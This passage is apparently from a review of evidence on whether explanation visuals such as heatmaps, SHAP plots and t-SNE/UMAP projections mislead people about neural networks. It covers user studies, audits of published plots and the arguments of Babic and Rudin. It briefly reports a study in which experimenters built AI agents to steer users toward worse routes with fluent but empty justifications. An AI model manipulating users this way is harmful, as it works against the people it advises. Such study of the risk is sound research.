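The colours made people feel they understood the model better. On the test, the online group answered 2.66 of eight questions correctly and the moderated group 2.85, against 1.86 expected from guessing, so both groups had learned a little. By the end, 72% of the online group and 63% of the moderated group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the colours.

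Writing an explanation lowered the ratings significantly only when a moderator was present. Online participants, who spent less time on the explanation, stayed about as confident as before until they saw their results. This matters in practice because nobody scores a physician's or an engineer's reading of a heatmap.

The experiment is good evidence that people overestimated their understanding while they had a heatmap, but weaker evidence that the heatmap caused this. The online group rated itself 4.33 before seeing any colours, higher than its final rating. Nobody took the test after seeing the predictions alone, so we can't tell whether the colours widened the gap between confidence and performance. The colours may even have narrowed it, if they improved people's predictions more than they raised their self-ratings.

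### Data scientists and plots they could not describe

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used plots from SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so a plot of the curves shows exactly what the model does.

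Kaur and colleagues built six common problems into the task. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed. Across all six problems, participants noticed 2.5 on average, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They nevertheless rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

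Unlike the loan study, a survey of 197 data scientists compared responses to real and altered plots. About half saw the real plots. The others saw plots on which Kaur and colleagues had rearranged the names of the inputs, so that the least important appeared to be the most important. The two groups did not differ significantly in their confidence that the explanations were reasonable, or in how ready they thought the model was for use. But those who saw the altered plots had significantly less confidence in the model itself. They had noticed that something was wrong, although few said they suspected the model or the tool.

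All the participants had a tutorial, but few could explain what the axis showing each input's score meant. Kaur and colleagues found that 5.6% described it accurately for plots of a single prediction, and 1.9% for plots of the whole model. About half got it entirely wrong, often by mistaking the score for the model's prediction.

Their confidence had a correlation of 0.49 with their accuracy on simple questions about the plots. People with more experience of machine learning read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. The GAM plots produced more correct answers and more confidence than the SHAP plots. Confidence can rise with accuracy even if nearly everyone is too confident, and the answers about the axes suggest that many people were.

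### When heatmaps help people predict a network

Neither of these studies used images or a neural network, but Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) used both in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They showed 64 people 14 photographs, each of a cat or a horse, and asked whether a convolutional network would recognise the animal. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones along with the network's verdicts: six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps over these examples, made by layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output score among the pixels by working backwards through the layers.

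Participants with heatmaps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The heatmaps highlighted particular features of an image, such as the rails in a photograph of a train, from which a reader could infer that the network responds to rails. But knowing one such feature helped participants little in predicting whether the network would succeed on the next picture.

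Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found a much larger benefit in some cases. Their experiments involved 1,150 people, with about 30 in each group for each set of images. Participants first studied images with a network's labels and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the network's labels for new images without heatmaps. Hiding the heatmaps at this stage matters because a heatmap can reveal the label without helping anyone learn a rule.

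Colin and colleagues also included a group that saw uninformative maps, which marked whatever stands out to the human eye and had nothing to do with the network. If any coloured overlay made people look harder at the photographs, this group would improve too. They then calculated

Utility = (accuracy after training with the maps) / (accuracy after training without maps)

A value above 1 means that the maps helped. The percentages below are averages over the three sessions of each experiment.

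| Images | No map | Uninformative map | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM | Utility of Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 58.6% | 65.6% | 82.5% | 1.34 |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 76.7% | 84.8% | 82.6% | 1.10 |
| ImageNet | 59.9% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 53.7% | 0.90 |

The husky and wolf network had learned the shortcut of judging by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. A Grad-CAM map makes this easy to see because the colour falls beside the animal. Participants who had trained with these maps could then predict the network's labels far better than the others. This is a clear case of people gaining actual understanding from a heatmap. Uninformative maps gave no benefit, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any heatmap would have helped.

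All six heatmap methods helped somewhat on the leaves, which are hard for non-experts to classify, but none helped on the ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. Utility scores for the photographs ranged from 0.90 to 1.00. This result is discouraging for anyone who wants to use heatmaps to investigate a network's mistakes.

A likely reason is that knowing where the network looked was enough to learn the rule in the husky task but not in the ImageNet task. Grad-CAM can show where the network looked but not what it found there. Colin and colleagues support this explanation with two perceptual measures, one of how complex a map is and one of how hard it is to tell which features drive the decision. These predicted failures better than the faithfulness measures they considered, none of which appeared to predict whether a method would help people. The rankings from tests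 that remove pixels therefore don't indicate which heatmap a person should use.

Utility depends only on accuracy, so these results can't show whether the participants who did badly on ImageNet knew they were doing badly. Someone who learned nothing from a heatmap and knew it would not be under an illusion of understanding.

### Telling correct predictions from wrong ones

In practice, people can usually see a network's output and need to decide whether to believe it, not predict it. *HIVE* (Kim et al., 2021) tested this with nearly 1,000 participants and four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM. In one task, participants saw four possible predictions for an image, each with its explanation, and had to identify the correct one. The explanations were not distinct enough for people to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, and people trusted the explanations even when the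 prediction was wrong.

Colin and colleagues object that Kim and colleagues made comparisons between methods unfair by simplifying some of the explanations to make the task easier. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the study's questionnaire asks for finely graded ratings of vague concepts, on which people differ greatly. It also argues that the questionnaire misrepresents methods that compare parts of an image with stored examples, because it hides how strongly each part matched. This last objection does not apply to Grad-CAM, which makes no such comparisons.

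Much more data on reliance comes from skin diagnosis. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to judge whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from a neural network that was right about ten and wrong about two. One group saw only the network's prediction and its stated confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images.

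The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, show what each format added.

| Format | AI correct | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The heatmap made almost no difference. Compared with the prediction alone, it was associated with about one point more accuracy when the network was right and one point less when it was wrong. If the heatmap had helped people spot errors, their accuracy on the wrong predictions should have fallen less than it did with the prediction alone. People did better overall because they followed a network that was usually right. On these figures, if the network had been right less than about 62% of the time and people had followed it just as readily, they would have done worse with the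 prediction and heatmap than with no help.

Written explanations produced the largest gains and the largest losses, and the loss when the network was wrong was significantly larger than with the prediction alone. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fluent story creates an illusion of understanding, whereas a heatmap leaves the reader to work out what it means. They did not test this idea directly. They asked people how confident they were in their diagnoses, not how well they thought they understood the network.

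Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the condition in a photograph from an open list of skin diseases. Accuracy rose most, by about 26 percentage points, when physicians saw only the prediction. But their confidence rose significantly, by about 3 points, only in the groups that saw heatmaps or written explanations. This resembles an illusion of understanding, which would raise confidence without raising accuracy. The evidence is weak, though, because a significant rise in one group and a non-significant rise in another does not show that the groups differ.

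The physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the network was wrong, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects people from bad advice. Some of this protection may be an artefact of the task, because the physicians gave the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time without help, so a misleading prediction could not lower their accuracy much. Results from 320 medical students who did the same task support the conclusion better. The students were more likely than the physicians to be right only when the network was right, and so were participants with less knowledge of skin disease.

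The people with the most to gain from an explanation were also the least able to notice when it was wrong. Among the lay participants, those who followed the network in this way had been right 65.8% of the time before they saw any advice, compared with 72.5% for the rest.

### Whether images persuade by themselves

Studies of brain scans provide the best-known evidence on the common worry that a technical picture convinces people simply by looking scientific. In 2008, David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that readers rated the reasoning in short articles about brain research as sounder when the articles included a brain image than when they included a bar chart or no picture. In 2013, Robert Michael and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, and concluded that a brain image had little or no influence on whether readers agreed with an article.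 The 2008 finding is therefore a poor basis for claims about pictures of networks.

Work on AI offers somewhat better evidence that decoration can persuade. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lai and Tan asked people to identify fake reviews with a classifier's help. Highlighting words increased trust in the classifier's predictions even when the words were chosen at random. Random highlighting could not have informed anyone, so its mere presence must have increased their trust. Data scientists who saw Kaur and colleagues' rearranged plots considered these nonsensical explanations about as reasonable as real ones. But they had less confidence in the model, so the content of the plots still mattered to them.

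Highlighting can also dispel an illusion. In another experiment that Alqaraawi and colleagues describe, Springer and Whittaker built a system that judged the emotional tone of people's accounts of their own experiences and highlighted the words it relied on. Users thought well of the system at first. Their opinion fell when they realised from the highlights, which accurately showed a simple computation, that the system weighed individual words and ignored context.

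Words may be more persuasive than pictures. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people maps with several routes between two places, each marked with its travel time. Participants chose a route, read a recommendation from an AI agent, and chose again. The agents promoted routes that were typically longer, as they might if a shop owner paid them to, and their justifications gave no genuine reason to take those routes. One agent wrote long, truthful generalities about topography and traffic signals, and another compared its route only with slower ones.

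Of the 50 participants, 44 changed their minds at least once, but each had several opportunities to do so, so this figure overstates the agents' influence. The two agents just described succeeded more than 43% of the time, while one that recited formulas succeeded 15% of the time and one that flattered the user 18%. Masters and colleagues made a comparison agent that also recommended a route against the participant's interest, but gave no explanation and listed the routes in a table by speed. It changed people's choices 10.7% of the time. The table made the better route easier to find, so the missing explanation may not account for the whole difference.

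The agents explained route recommendations rather than the workings of a network, and they used no heatmaps. But both here and in the skin study, people were most easily led by text that appeared to give reasons, which makes it doubtful that visual form is what persuades them.

### The missing experiments on projected hidden states

These experiments showed people tables, photographs with heatmaps, highlighted words and written text, but never a scatterplot of hidden states. The claim that t-SNE, UMAP and PCA plots give people an illusion of understanding a network therefore has much less behavioural evidence than the same claim about heatmaps, although the mathematical evidence against the plots is stronger. Proofs that two very different datasets can have the same t-SNE plot do not show what people conclude from the plot.

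*The Flatland Fallacy* argues that simple, low-dimensional accounts of a complex phenomenon make people feel they understand it better than they do. The paper is about how psychologists think, and it draws on general findings, such as people's strong feeling of knowing things they then fail to recall. Its argument would apply naturally to scatterplots, but the paper does not test whether they have this effect.

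The closest evidence comes from the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which annotators found patterns even in most random directions of the hidden space. But the annotators read sentences instead of looking at plotted points, and they were asked to find patterns, not to say how well they understood the network or to predict its behaviour.

The results for heatmaps might not carry over to projections of hidden states. Most people who look at these projections are researchers, and some know that distances in a t-SNE plot are unreliable. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, experience was associated with better reading and more caution. On the other hand, readers of a scatterplot have less to check their interpretation against, because there is no photograph beneath it. With a heatmap of a husky, anyone can see that the colour has fallen on the snow.

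Researchers already have the materials to test directly whether these pictures mislead people. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network that output an easy and a hard feature perfectly, yet its PCA plot showed only the easy one. An experimenter could show this plot to one group but not another, then ask both whether the network can output the hard feature and how sure they are. The correct answer is yes, so if the group with the plot answered no more often and with more confidence, the picture would have caused an illusion. Bergam and colleagues' blood-cell data could be used to test how people read gaps between clusters, because the real cells and their impostors have nearly the same plot but very different degrees of separation. Readers who know how t-SNE works should decline to estimate the separation from the plot, and the experiment would measure how many do.

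## How the pictures are read in published research and in medicine

Researchers who publish a plot choose the projection method, its settings and the conclusion, and can get any of these wrong, whereas participants in an experiment are given the picture and the question. Several research groups have audited published plots to see how authors use them. These audits show what authors claimed, but not how well they thought they understood their data.

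### Scatterplots in four sciences

For *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), Cashman, Keller and colleagues sampled papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Their database search returned 52,141 papers from the preceding five years. They kept the 21,083 that had more than five citations, sampled 500 from each field, and obtained the full text of 930. Of these, 347 contained a plot of projected data. Four reviewers each picked five of the 347 per field at random. The team then removed nine papers that the database had filed under the wrong field and read the remaining 71 closely.

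Most of the plots showed measurements rather than hidden states. One exception was a physics paper that plotted the first two principal components of a hidden layer in a network that generates simulated events. The review is therefore mainly evidence about how scientists read projections in general.

Of the 71 papers, 46 (65%) compared clusters with one another, and 34 (48%) gave a meaning to the axes, quadrants or regions of the whole plot. Only nine discussed the position of a single point. So scientists rely mostly on the large-scale layout, which t-SNE and UMAP preserve least well.

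Cashman and colleagues describe misuse as common. Authors often looked for clusters with PCA, which an earlier user study had found less suitable for this than t-SNE or UMAP. They also commonly interpreted distances between clusters in plots made by methods that don't preserve those distances. Some labelled meaningless axes "UMAP1" and "UMAP2", and others ran statistical tests on the projected coordinates. The review gives examples of these mistakes but doesn't count how often they occur.

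Two dots in a PCA plot can never be farther apart than the original points, because the plot only drops coordinates. A wide gap between two groups is therefore a real gap in the data. A compact group is less reliable, since its members may lie far apart along a component that the plot omits. PCA was by far the most common method in the 71 papers, which may make some of the misreadings less serious than they would be with t-SNE. Many of the datasets also had few dimensions for a plot to omit. The average was 12 in physics and 19 in business, compared with 2,186 in biology.

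Authors most often used a projection to confirm what they already expected. In one physics paper, researchers measured honey with an electronic "tongue" and took separate clusters in a PCA plot as confirmation that the device could identify which flower the honey came from. Cashman and colleagues suggest training a classifier on all the measurements instead, because a projection always loses some information.

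That loss matters most when the expected clusters fail to appear. In one chemistry paper, PCA did not clearly separate three species of turmeric plant. The researchers suspected that the components had failed to represent the original variables, and a method that used the species labels did separate the three. Similarly, diagnoses that overlap in a plot of hidden states may still be separable in the hidden states themselves.

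### Misuse among visualisation researchers

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2026), Jeon, Park and colleagues reviewed 136 papers from visualisation journals and conferences and counted misuses. Visualisation researchers ought to know these methods better than most scientists do. t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31.

Two coders recorded what each paper's authors wanted to learn from a plot, then checked whether benchmarks and user studies had found the method suitable for that purpose. By this standard, t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbours, outliers or clusters. PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to match distances on the page to the original distances, are suitable for judging distances or densities. Authors looking for neighbours or clusters mostly used a suitable method, but those who wanted to judge distances, densities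 or the separation of classes often used t-SNE or UMAP. About half of the uses of PCA and MDS were also unsuitable.

Judging how well classes separate is the task that matters most for neural networks. Jeon and colleagues note that researchers commonly use plots to show how a trained model tells classes apart, as in the skin and tissue plots described earlier. t-SNE and UMAP show fairly well how much classes mix, but they exaggerate the distances between classes.

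In this count, a misuse is a mismatch between method and task. Jeon and colleagues did not check whether the papers' conclusions were false, and some were probably true. The coders sometimes had to infer the task from a paper's case studies, and their initial agreement was imperfect (a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). The count may also miss some misuses. Jeon and colleagues classed t-SNE as suitable for finding outliers, based on a user study, but Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE pulls even extreme outliers towards the other points.

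*Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023), a review of visual tools for machine learning, reports that t-SNE and similar projections appeared in 16 of the papers it covers (30.8%) and heatmaps in five (9.6%). Researchers seemed to acknowledge in only two papers that such projections can suggest structure that doesn't exist, and in both cases they had decided not to use them.

Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users to find out why people misuse the methods. Half were visual analytics researchers. Five interviewees said that colleagues had recommended t-SNE or UMAP. One said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification." Three used UMAP because they feared that reviewers would criticise an alternative. Four knew of no methods besides t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and two of them could hardly tell the three apart. Two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested the same three methods.

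Eight of the 12 had adjusted the settings by hand to get a clear or attractive plot with well-separated groups. This habit may do more harm than ignorance about distances, because it affects which plots get published. If an author tries ten settings and prints the plot with the widest gaps, part of the separation comes from the search, and readers never see the other nine plots. In separate interviews by Jeon and colleagues, two of eight specialists suspected that people are naturally biased towards clearly separated clusters. These small samples show that people have such reasons for choosing a plot, but not how common the reasons are.

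### The dispute over single-cell plots

Biologists have argued about the same methods. They measure the activity of tens of thousands of genes in individual cells, so each cell becomes a long list of numbers, much like a hidden state. *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* describes the standard procedure, in which biologists shorten the lists with PCA, link each cell to its nearest neighbours, and use the links both to group the cells into clusters and to draw a UMAP plot.

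In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that reducing data from hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts it. They found the distortions so extensive that they consider the resulting plots counter-productive for exploring biological data, and they recommend projections designed to test a particular hypothesis. They also say the plots are as arbitrary as forcing the data into the shape of an elephant.

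Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, agree that t-SNE and UMAP lose the original distances, but they consider the measures behind Chari and Pachter's conclusion inadequate. They prefer to measure whether neighbouring cells in the original data remain neighbours in the plot, and whether cells of the same type stay together. They conclude that, by these standards, the plots can provide biologically relevant information.

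Both sides can be right about the same plot. Suppose cell types A and B are closely related, at a distance of 1 from each other, and both are at a distance of 10 from type C. A plot that places the three types at the corners of an equilateral triangle gets the distances badly wrong, but it may still preserve every cell's neighbours and type. A biologist could correctly conclude from it that there are three types, but would be misled into thinking that all three are equally related.

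The dispute is therefore partly about what people use the plots for. Lause and colleagues defend using them to look for groups or neighbours, but their defence doesn't cover comparing the distances between groups, which the audits found that authors often do.

Keeping types together is also a weak test if the types come from the same procedure as the plot. The clustering program and UMAP both start from the neighbour links, so if biologists colour the dots by cluster, each colour will tend to form its own patch whether or not the clusters are real cell types. Labels from a separate experiment would be a better test. The diagnoses used to colour plots of hidden states usually come from outside the network, which avoids this problem. But if the network was trained on those diagnoses, training has already pushed it to separate them.

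Defenders of the plots also point to discoveries made with them. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) lists some from its authors' own work, including unexpected clusters of retracted papers in collections of abstracts and a common precursor of two cell types. These examples show that a distorted picture can lead to a real finding, but not how many false leads such pictures produce. False leads do less harm if someone tests them. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) advises readers to run experiments to validate anything they see in a UMAP plot. For neural networks, the interventions described earlier can provide that validation.

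People also disagree about whether the plots belong in finished papers. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* argues that they help readers find their way around a dataset and make research more transparent. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, considers UMAP powerful for exploration but thinks people who don't understand it can easily misinterpret the results. He later reran his own example after making sure the program treated its input as distances, a detail the finished plot doesn't show.

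### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

Researchers can compare the area a medical heatmap highlights with a physician's judgement of where the disease is. In 2022, Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and their colleagues did this for seven widely used heatmap methods and ten conditions that doctors diagnose from chest X-rays, such as lung lesions, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. The heatmaps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating the signs of disease, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

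This is a good reason not to use the maps to locate disease. It doesn't show that they misrepresent the network, because a network may rely on something a radiologist would ignore. Suppose it recognises a collapsed lung by the drain already inserted to treat it. A faithful map would highlight the drain and score poorly against the radiologist's marking of the lung, while one that always highlighted the lungs might score well despite being wrong about the network. Similarly, the Grad-CAM maps of huskies and wolves were helpful because they did not mark the animal.

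A faithful map can also score badly on overlap with a lesion because it is coarse. In a Grad-CAM map from a ResNet-50, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of the image. If a lesion fills a quarter of one cell and the map marks only that cell, three quarters of the marked area lies outside the lesion, even though the map correctly shows which location raised the model's output.

As Harvard Medical School explains, heatmaps could let doctors check whether a network focuses on the same areas they would. Imprecise heatmaps make this check unreliable. For example, a network might rely on the lesion in 90 of 100 X-rays and on something irrelevant in the other 10. If the heatmap misses the lesion in 30 of the 90 and in all of the 10, the doctor sees 40 suspicious maps, 30 of which are false alarms. To find out whether the map or the network is at fault, researchers need a network whose evidence they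 already know, such as one they trained to respond to a mark they had added to the images.

### Measuring the distortion

Authors of scatterplots could report how many neighbours their plots get right. Let N be the set of a hidden state's nearest neighbours in the original space, and M the set of dots that a reader would take to be its neighbours on the page. Then

precision = (number of points in both N and M) / (number in M)

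recall = (number of points in both N and M) / (number in N)

If a hidden state has 20 true neighbours, and eight of the ten dots around it in the picture are among them, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.4. The reader can trust most of the nearby dots but will miss 12 of the true neighbours. If the number of nearby dots equals the number of true neighbours, precision and recall are equal.

Trustworthiness and continuity are two common measures of how well a plot preserves neighbours. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara, 2026) describes trustworthiness as the extent to which neighbours on the page were neighbours in the original data, and continuity as the extent to which original neighbours are still neighbours on the page. Stress instead measures the mismatch between all the distances on the page and all the original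 distances. A plot can score well on trustworthiness and badly on stress, so authors need to report the measure that matches their claim.

Scores such as stress, trustworthiness and continuity are more useful for comparing plots than for judging a single one. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) ask what a stress of 0.2 means. They also point out that trustworthiness and continuity depend on how many neighbours the analyst counts, and that nobody has settled whether this count should match the one used to make the plot.

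Van der Hoorn and colleagues' method helps explain why expected clusters are missing from a plot. t-SNE and UMAP first calculate how strongly each pair of points should attract, then place the dots. The method examines the attractions before the dots are placed. Its version of precision is the share of a point's total attraction that goes to points with the same label, and its version of recall reflects how many of the points with that label the point is linked to. If the attractions don't reflect the labels, no placement of the dots can show the clusters. If the attractions do reflect the labels and the clusters are still missing, the problem is in the placement.

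This could help someone interpret an overlap between two diagnoses, but the network may still separate them along a direction with too little variance to affect the attractions.

### Checking whether a pattern is stable

A simple precaution is to run the method several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine its random choices. *All the single cells* (2024), a guide for biologists who study the supporting cells of the nervous system, shows that UMAP can give a slightly different plot each time. A pattern that appears in only one run is probably an artifact of the layout.

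Hasan and colleagues tested the effect of changes in the data, which rerunning a method with new seeds doesn't do. They removed points, added noise or added outliers, and measured the distortion again at several strengths of each change. t-SNE performed well on the original data, but some of these changes made its clusters and trajectories unstable. Their results suggest that the instability Bergam and colleagues proved for t-SNE can also occur under changes that weren't designed to produce it.

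Other tools apply similar checks. DynamicViz repeatedly resamples the data and measures how much the distances between dots vary. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes a tool that flags unreliable placements and helps users choose the settings for t-SNE and UMAP, so they don't have to choose them by eye.

A stable pattern may still be misleading, like the parabola that PCA produces from random walks. Hasan and colleagues therefore treat stability as additional support for an interpretation, not as proof.

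### Reading rules and evidence that they work

Some guides list what readers should ignore. According to *All the single cells*, the distances between cell types in a UMAP plot have no meaning, and neither does their orientation. The plot mainly gives a rough idea of how many types there are and how cells differ within each type. Authors could easily print such a rule in a caption.

Influential guides to t-SNE and UMAP appeared in 2016 and 2019, but Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern of misuse in papers published afterwards. The guides may still have prevented some mistakes, since nobody knows how common misuse would have been without them. Jeon and colleagues recommend that analysts decide what they want to learn, choose a method and a distortion measure to match, use that measure to adjust the settings, and mark the badly placed points on the plot. This would discourage analysts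 from choosing the prettiest picture, but Jeon and colleagues have not tested whether it helps readers interpret the plots more accurately.

*t-viSNE* (2020) presents an interactive program for inspecting t-SNE plots and describes the results of its user study as promising. However, the program doesn't address the possibility that t-SNE will show clusters in random data, which is one of the easiest ways for a reader to be misled.

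In the study *A General Framework for Comparing Embedding Visualizations Across Class-Label Hierarchies*, participants compared plots using a view that highlighted differences in group size. Those who worked with single-cell data found differences more easily. Machine learning researchers were less sure how to use the view, and one said, "Groups do jump out; I'm just not sure how to interpret it." The study had only a handful of participants, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that an aid that works in biology may not work for people who study neural networks.

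Software can also do its important calculations without the flat picture. *PTOLEMY* (Wootton, Bromley and Setlur, 2026) presents a map of the steps in a data analysis. An embedding model turns a description of each step into a long list of numbers, and UMAP projects the lists onto the map. The program uses the full lists to calculate similarity and make recommendations, and the map only helps people navigate. In a comparison with a grid and a tree, the map made it easier for people to orient themselves and compare nearby steps, although ordered layouts made it easier to decide what to do next. Participants used the map to navigate their own work rather than to explain the embedding model, so the experiment did not test whether they understood the model or only thought they did.

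## Ersatz understanding: the case that the pictures mislead

The experiments and audits show that particular readers made mistakes with particular pictures. Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued more broadly in *Science* in July 2021 that a family of explanations, including heatmaps, is unlikely to help anyone understand a black box and likely to leave people thinking they understand it better than they do. They use "black box" to mean a model whose function from inputs to outputs nobody can follow at an ordinary human level, for instance because it has too many parameters.

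### The argument from a second function

Their argument has four steps:

1. To explain a black box, a second algorithm fits a simpler function to the black box's outputs.
2. The simpler function cannot match the black box perfectly, because then there would be no difference between the two.
3. The black box still makes the decisions, and the simpler function only supplies reasons afterwards. These need not be the actual reasons, or have any causal connection with them.
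4. A user who receives such reasons learns little about the black box's inner workings but has the impression of understanding them.

This impression is what they call ersatz understanding.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, restate the point with three functions. Let g be the unknown true relation between inputs and outcomes, f the black box that estimates g from data, and h the simple function that explains f. The function h is meant to reproduce f, not to approximate g. Their example is an imaginary law school that predicts applicants' future grades from their college grades and admission test scores. If f led to a rejection because of poor grades but h attributed it to the test score, the applicant might spend a year preparing to retake a test that hadn't caused the rejection.

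They also object that h is not unique. LIME, for example, chooses the h that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − h(z′)]² + Ω(h)

The sum runs over altered versions z of the input, and z′ is a simplified description of z, such as a list of the words it contains. The weight π(z) is larger for versions closer to the original, and Ω(h) penalizes complexity. No mathematical rule determines how to define closeness or complexity, so users who choose different definitions can get different explanations of the same decision.

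Two linear explanations of the same score at the same input can point in opposite directions if they are fitted over different ranges. Let the score be f(t) = t³ − 3t, let the input have t = 0, and let h be the straight line that best fits f over all values of t from −w to w, equally weighted. The slope of h is 3w²/5 − 3. With w = 1 the slope is −2.4, so the explanation is that raising t lowers the score. With w = 3 the slope is +2.4, so the explanation is that raising t increases the score. Both are good advice for changes of the right size, since f(0) = 0, f(1) = −2 and f(3) = 18. Someone given either explanation without the value of w cannot know which changes it covers.

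The claim that h cannot match f holds only across the whole range of inputs. Many networks are piecewise linear, so a linear h can equal f exactly within one region, though f is still needed everywhere else. But these regions can be tiny, so an h that is exact for one image may be useless for another. Ghorbani and colleagues found that adding barely visible noise to an image pushed most of a heatmap's highest-ranked pixels out of the top ranks. Babic and colleagues treat this instability as a separate fault, because a doctor would question an algorithm that gave competing explanations of nearly identical images.

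The last step of the argument is a claim about people, so reasoning about functions cannot establish it. Babic and colleagues support it by citing known weaknesses of users, who turn explanations into misleading stories, reason badly about probabilities and defer too much to automated systems. More direct evidence, though from a single task, comes from the lenders who overestimated how well they understood a loan model while they could see its colours.

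Babic and colleagues exempt researchers who use many different approximations of a black box to generate testable hypotheses. Carter and colleagues did something similar when they used an activation atlas to predict that a baseball would push a network towards "shark", and then tested the prediction. But the exemption doesn't cover everyone who uses a plot. Cashman and colleagues audited four sciences and found that researchers most often used projections to confirm what they already expected. People usually stop investigating once a plot confirms their expectation.

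Babic and colleagues still accept black boxes. They want regulators to ask for clinical trials of how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and to put less weight on whether anyone can explain it. Many physicians know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe and reasonably rely on the regulator's approval. People could trust a network that detects irregular heartbeats on the same basis. Babic and colleagues would also let users ask for the outputs on altered inputs, which resembles the direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend in place of attributions. For questions of justice, such as who should get a scarce dialysis machine, Babic and colleagues make an exception and would give up some accuracy for a model that people can inspect.

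### Models that need no separate explanation

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would extend that exception to high-stakes decisions in general. She too argues that an explanation necessarily differs from the model it explains. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when. Doctors use tests that are no more accurate than that, but they often learn later whether a test was right, and they don't get that feedback on a heatmap.

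Rudin's other objection is more damaging, because it would hold even if the fit were perfect. An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions while using completely different features. Suppose a model flags everyone with three or more previous arrests, and that of two equally large groups, 80% of the first and 20% of the second have that many. The rule "flag the first group" then agrees with the model 80% of the time, even though the model doesn't use group membership. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. According to Rudin, COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. She suggests calling such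 approximations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

Rudin proposes instead using a model simple enough to be its own explanation, such as a short list of rules or a sum of separate terms. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about a person, but she reports that three if-then rules about age and number of past crimes predict rearrest equally well. She also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are usually less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped her team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more.

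Rudin's examples are mostly tables in which each column means something, while the networks whose hidden states people plot usually work with images or text. She accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, although she believes designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. Babic and colleagues are less hopeful and say that requiring interpretability in general would essentially mean giving up deep learning. Babic and Cohen take a similar view of the drawbacks, but would rather face the trade-off openly than accept explanations that only appear to avoid it.

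Interpretable design ensures that the explanation matches the model, but not that people understand the explanation. Kaur and colleagues observed data scientists, some of whom had plots showing exactly what a generalised additive model computed. The participants as a whole still overlooked most of the planted faults.

### From false reasons to missing reasons

Babic and colleagues mention heatmaps as one form of post hoc explanation, but their argument fits some heatmaps much better than others. LIME can colour the patches of a photograph by their weights in its fitted function, and everything Babic and colleagues say about h applies to the result. Their argument fits PCA plots and Grad-CAM maps poorly. PCA finds its directions from the hidden states alone, and Grad-CAM applies a fixed formula to the network's own activations and gradients. Neither method fits a substitute function to the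 outputs, so there is no h whose reasons could differ from those of f. In a ResNet-50, each cell of the full Grad-CAM map is an actual contribution to the class score.

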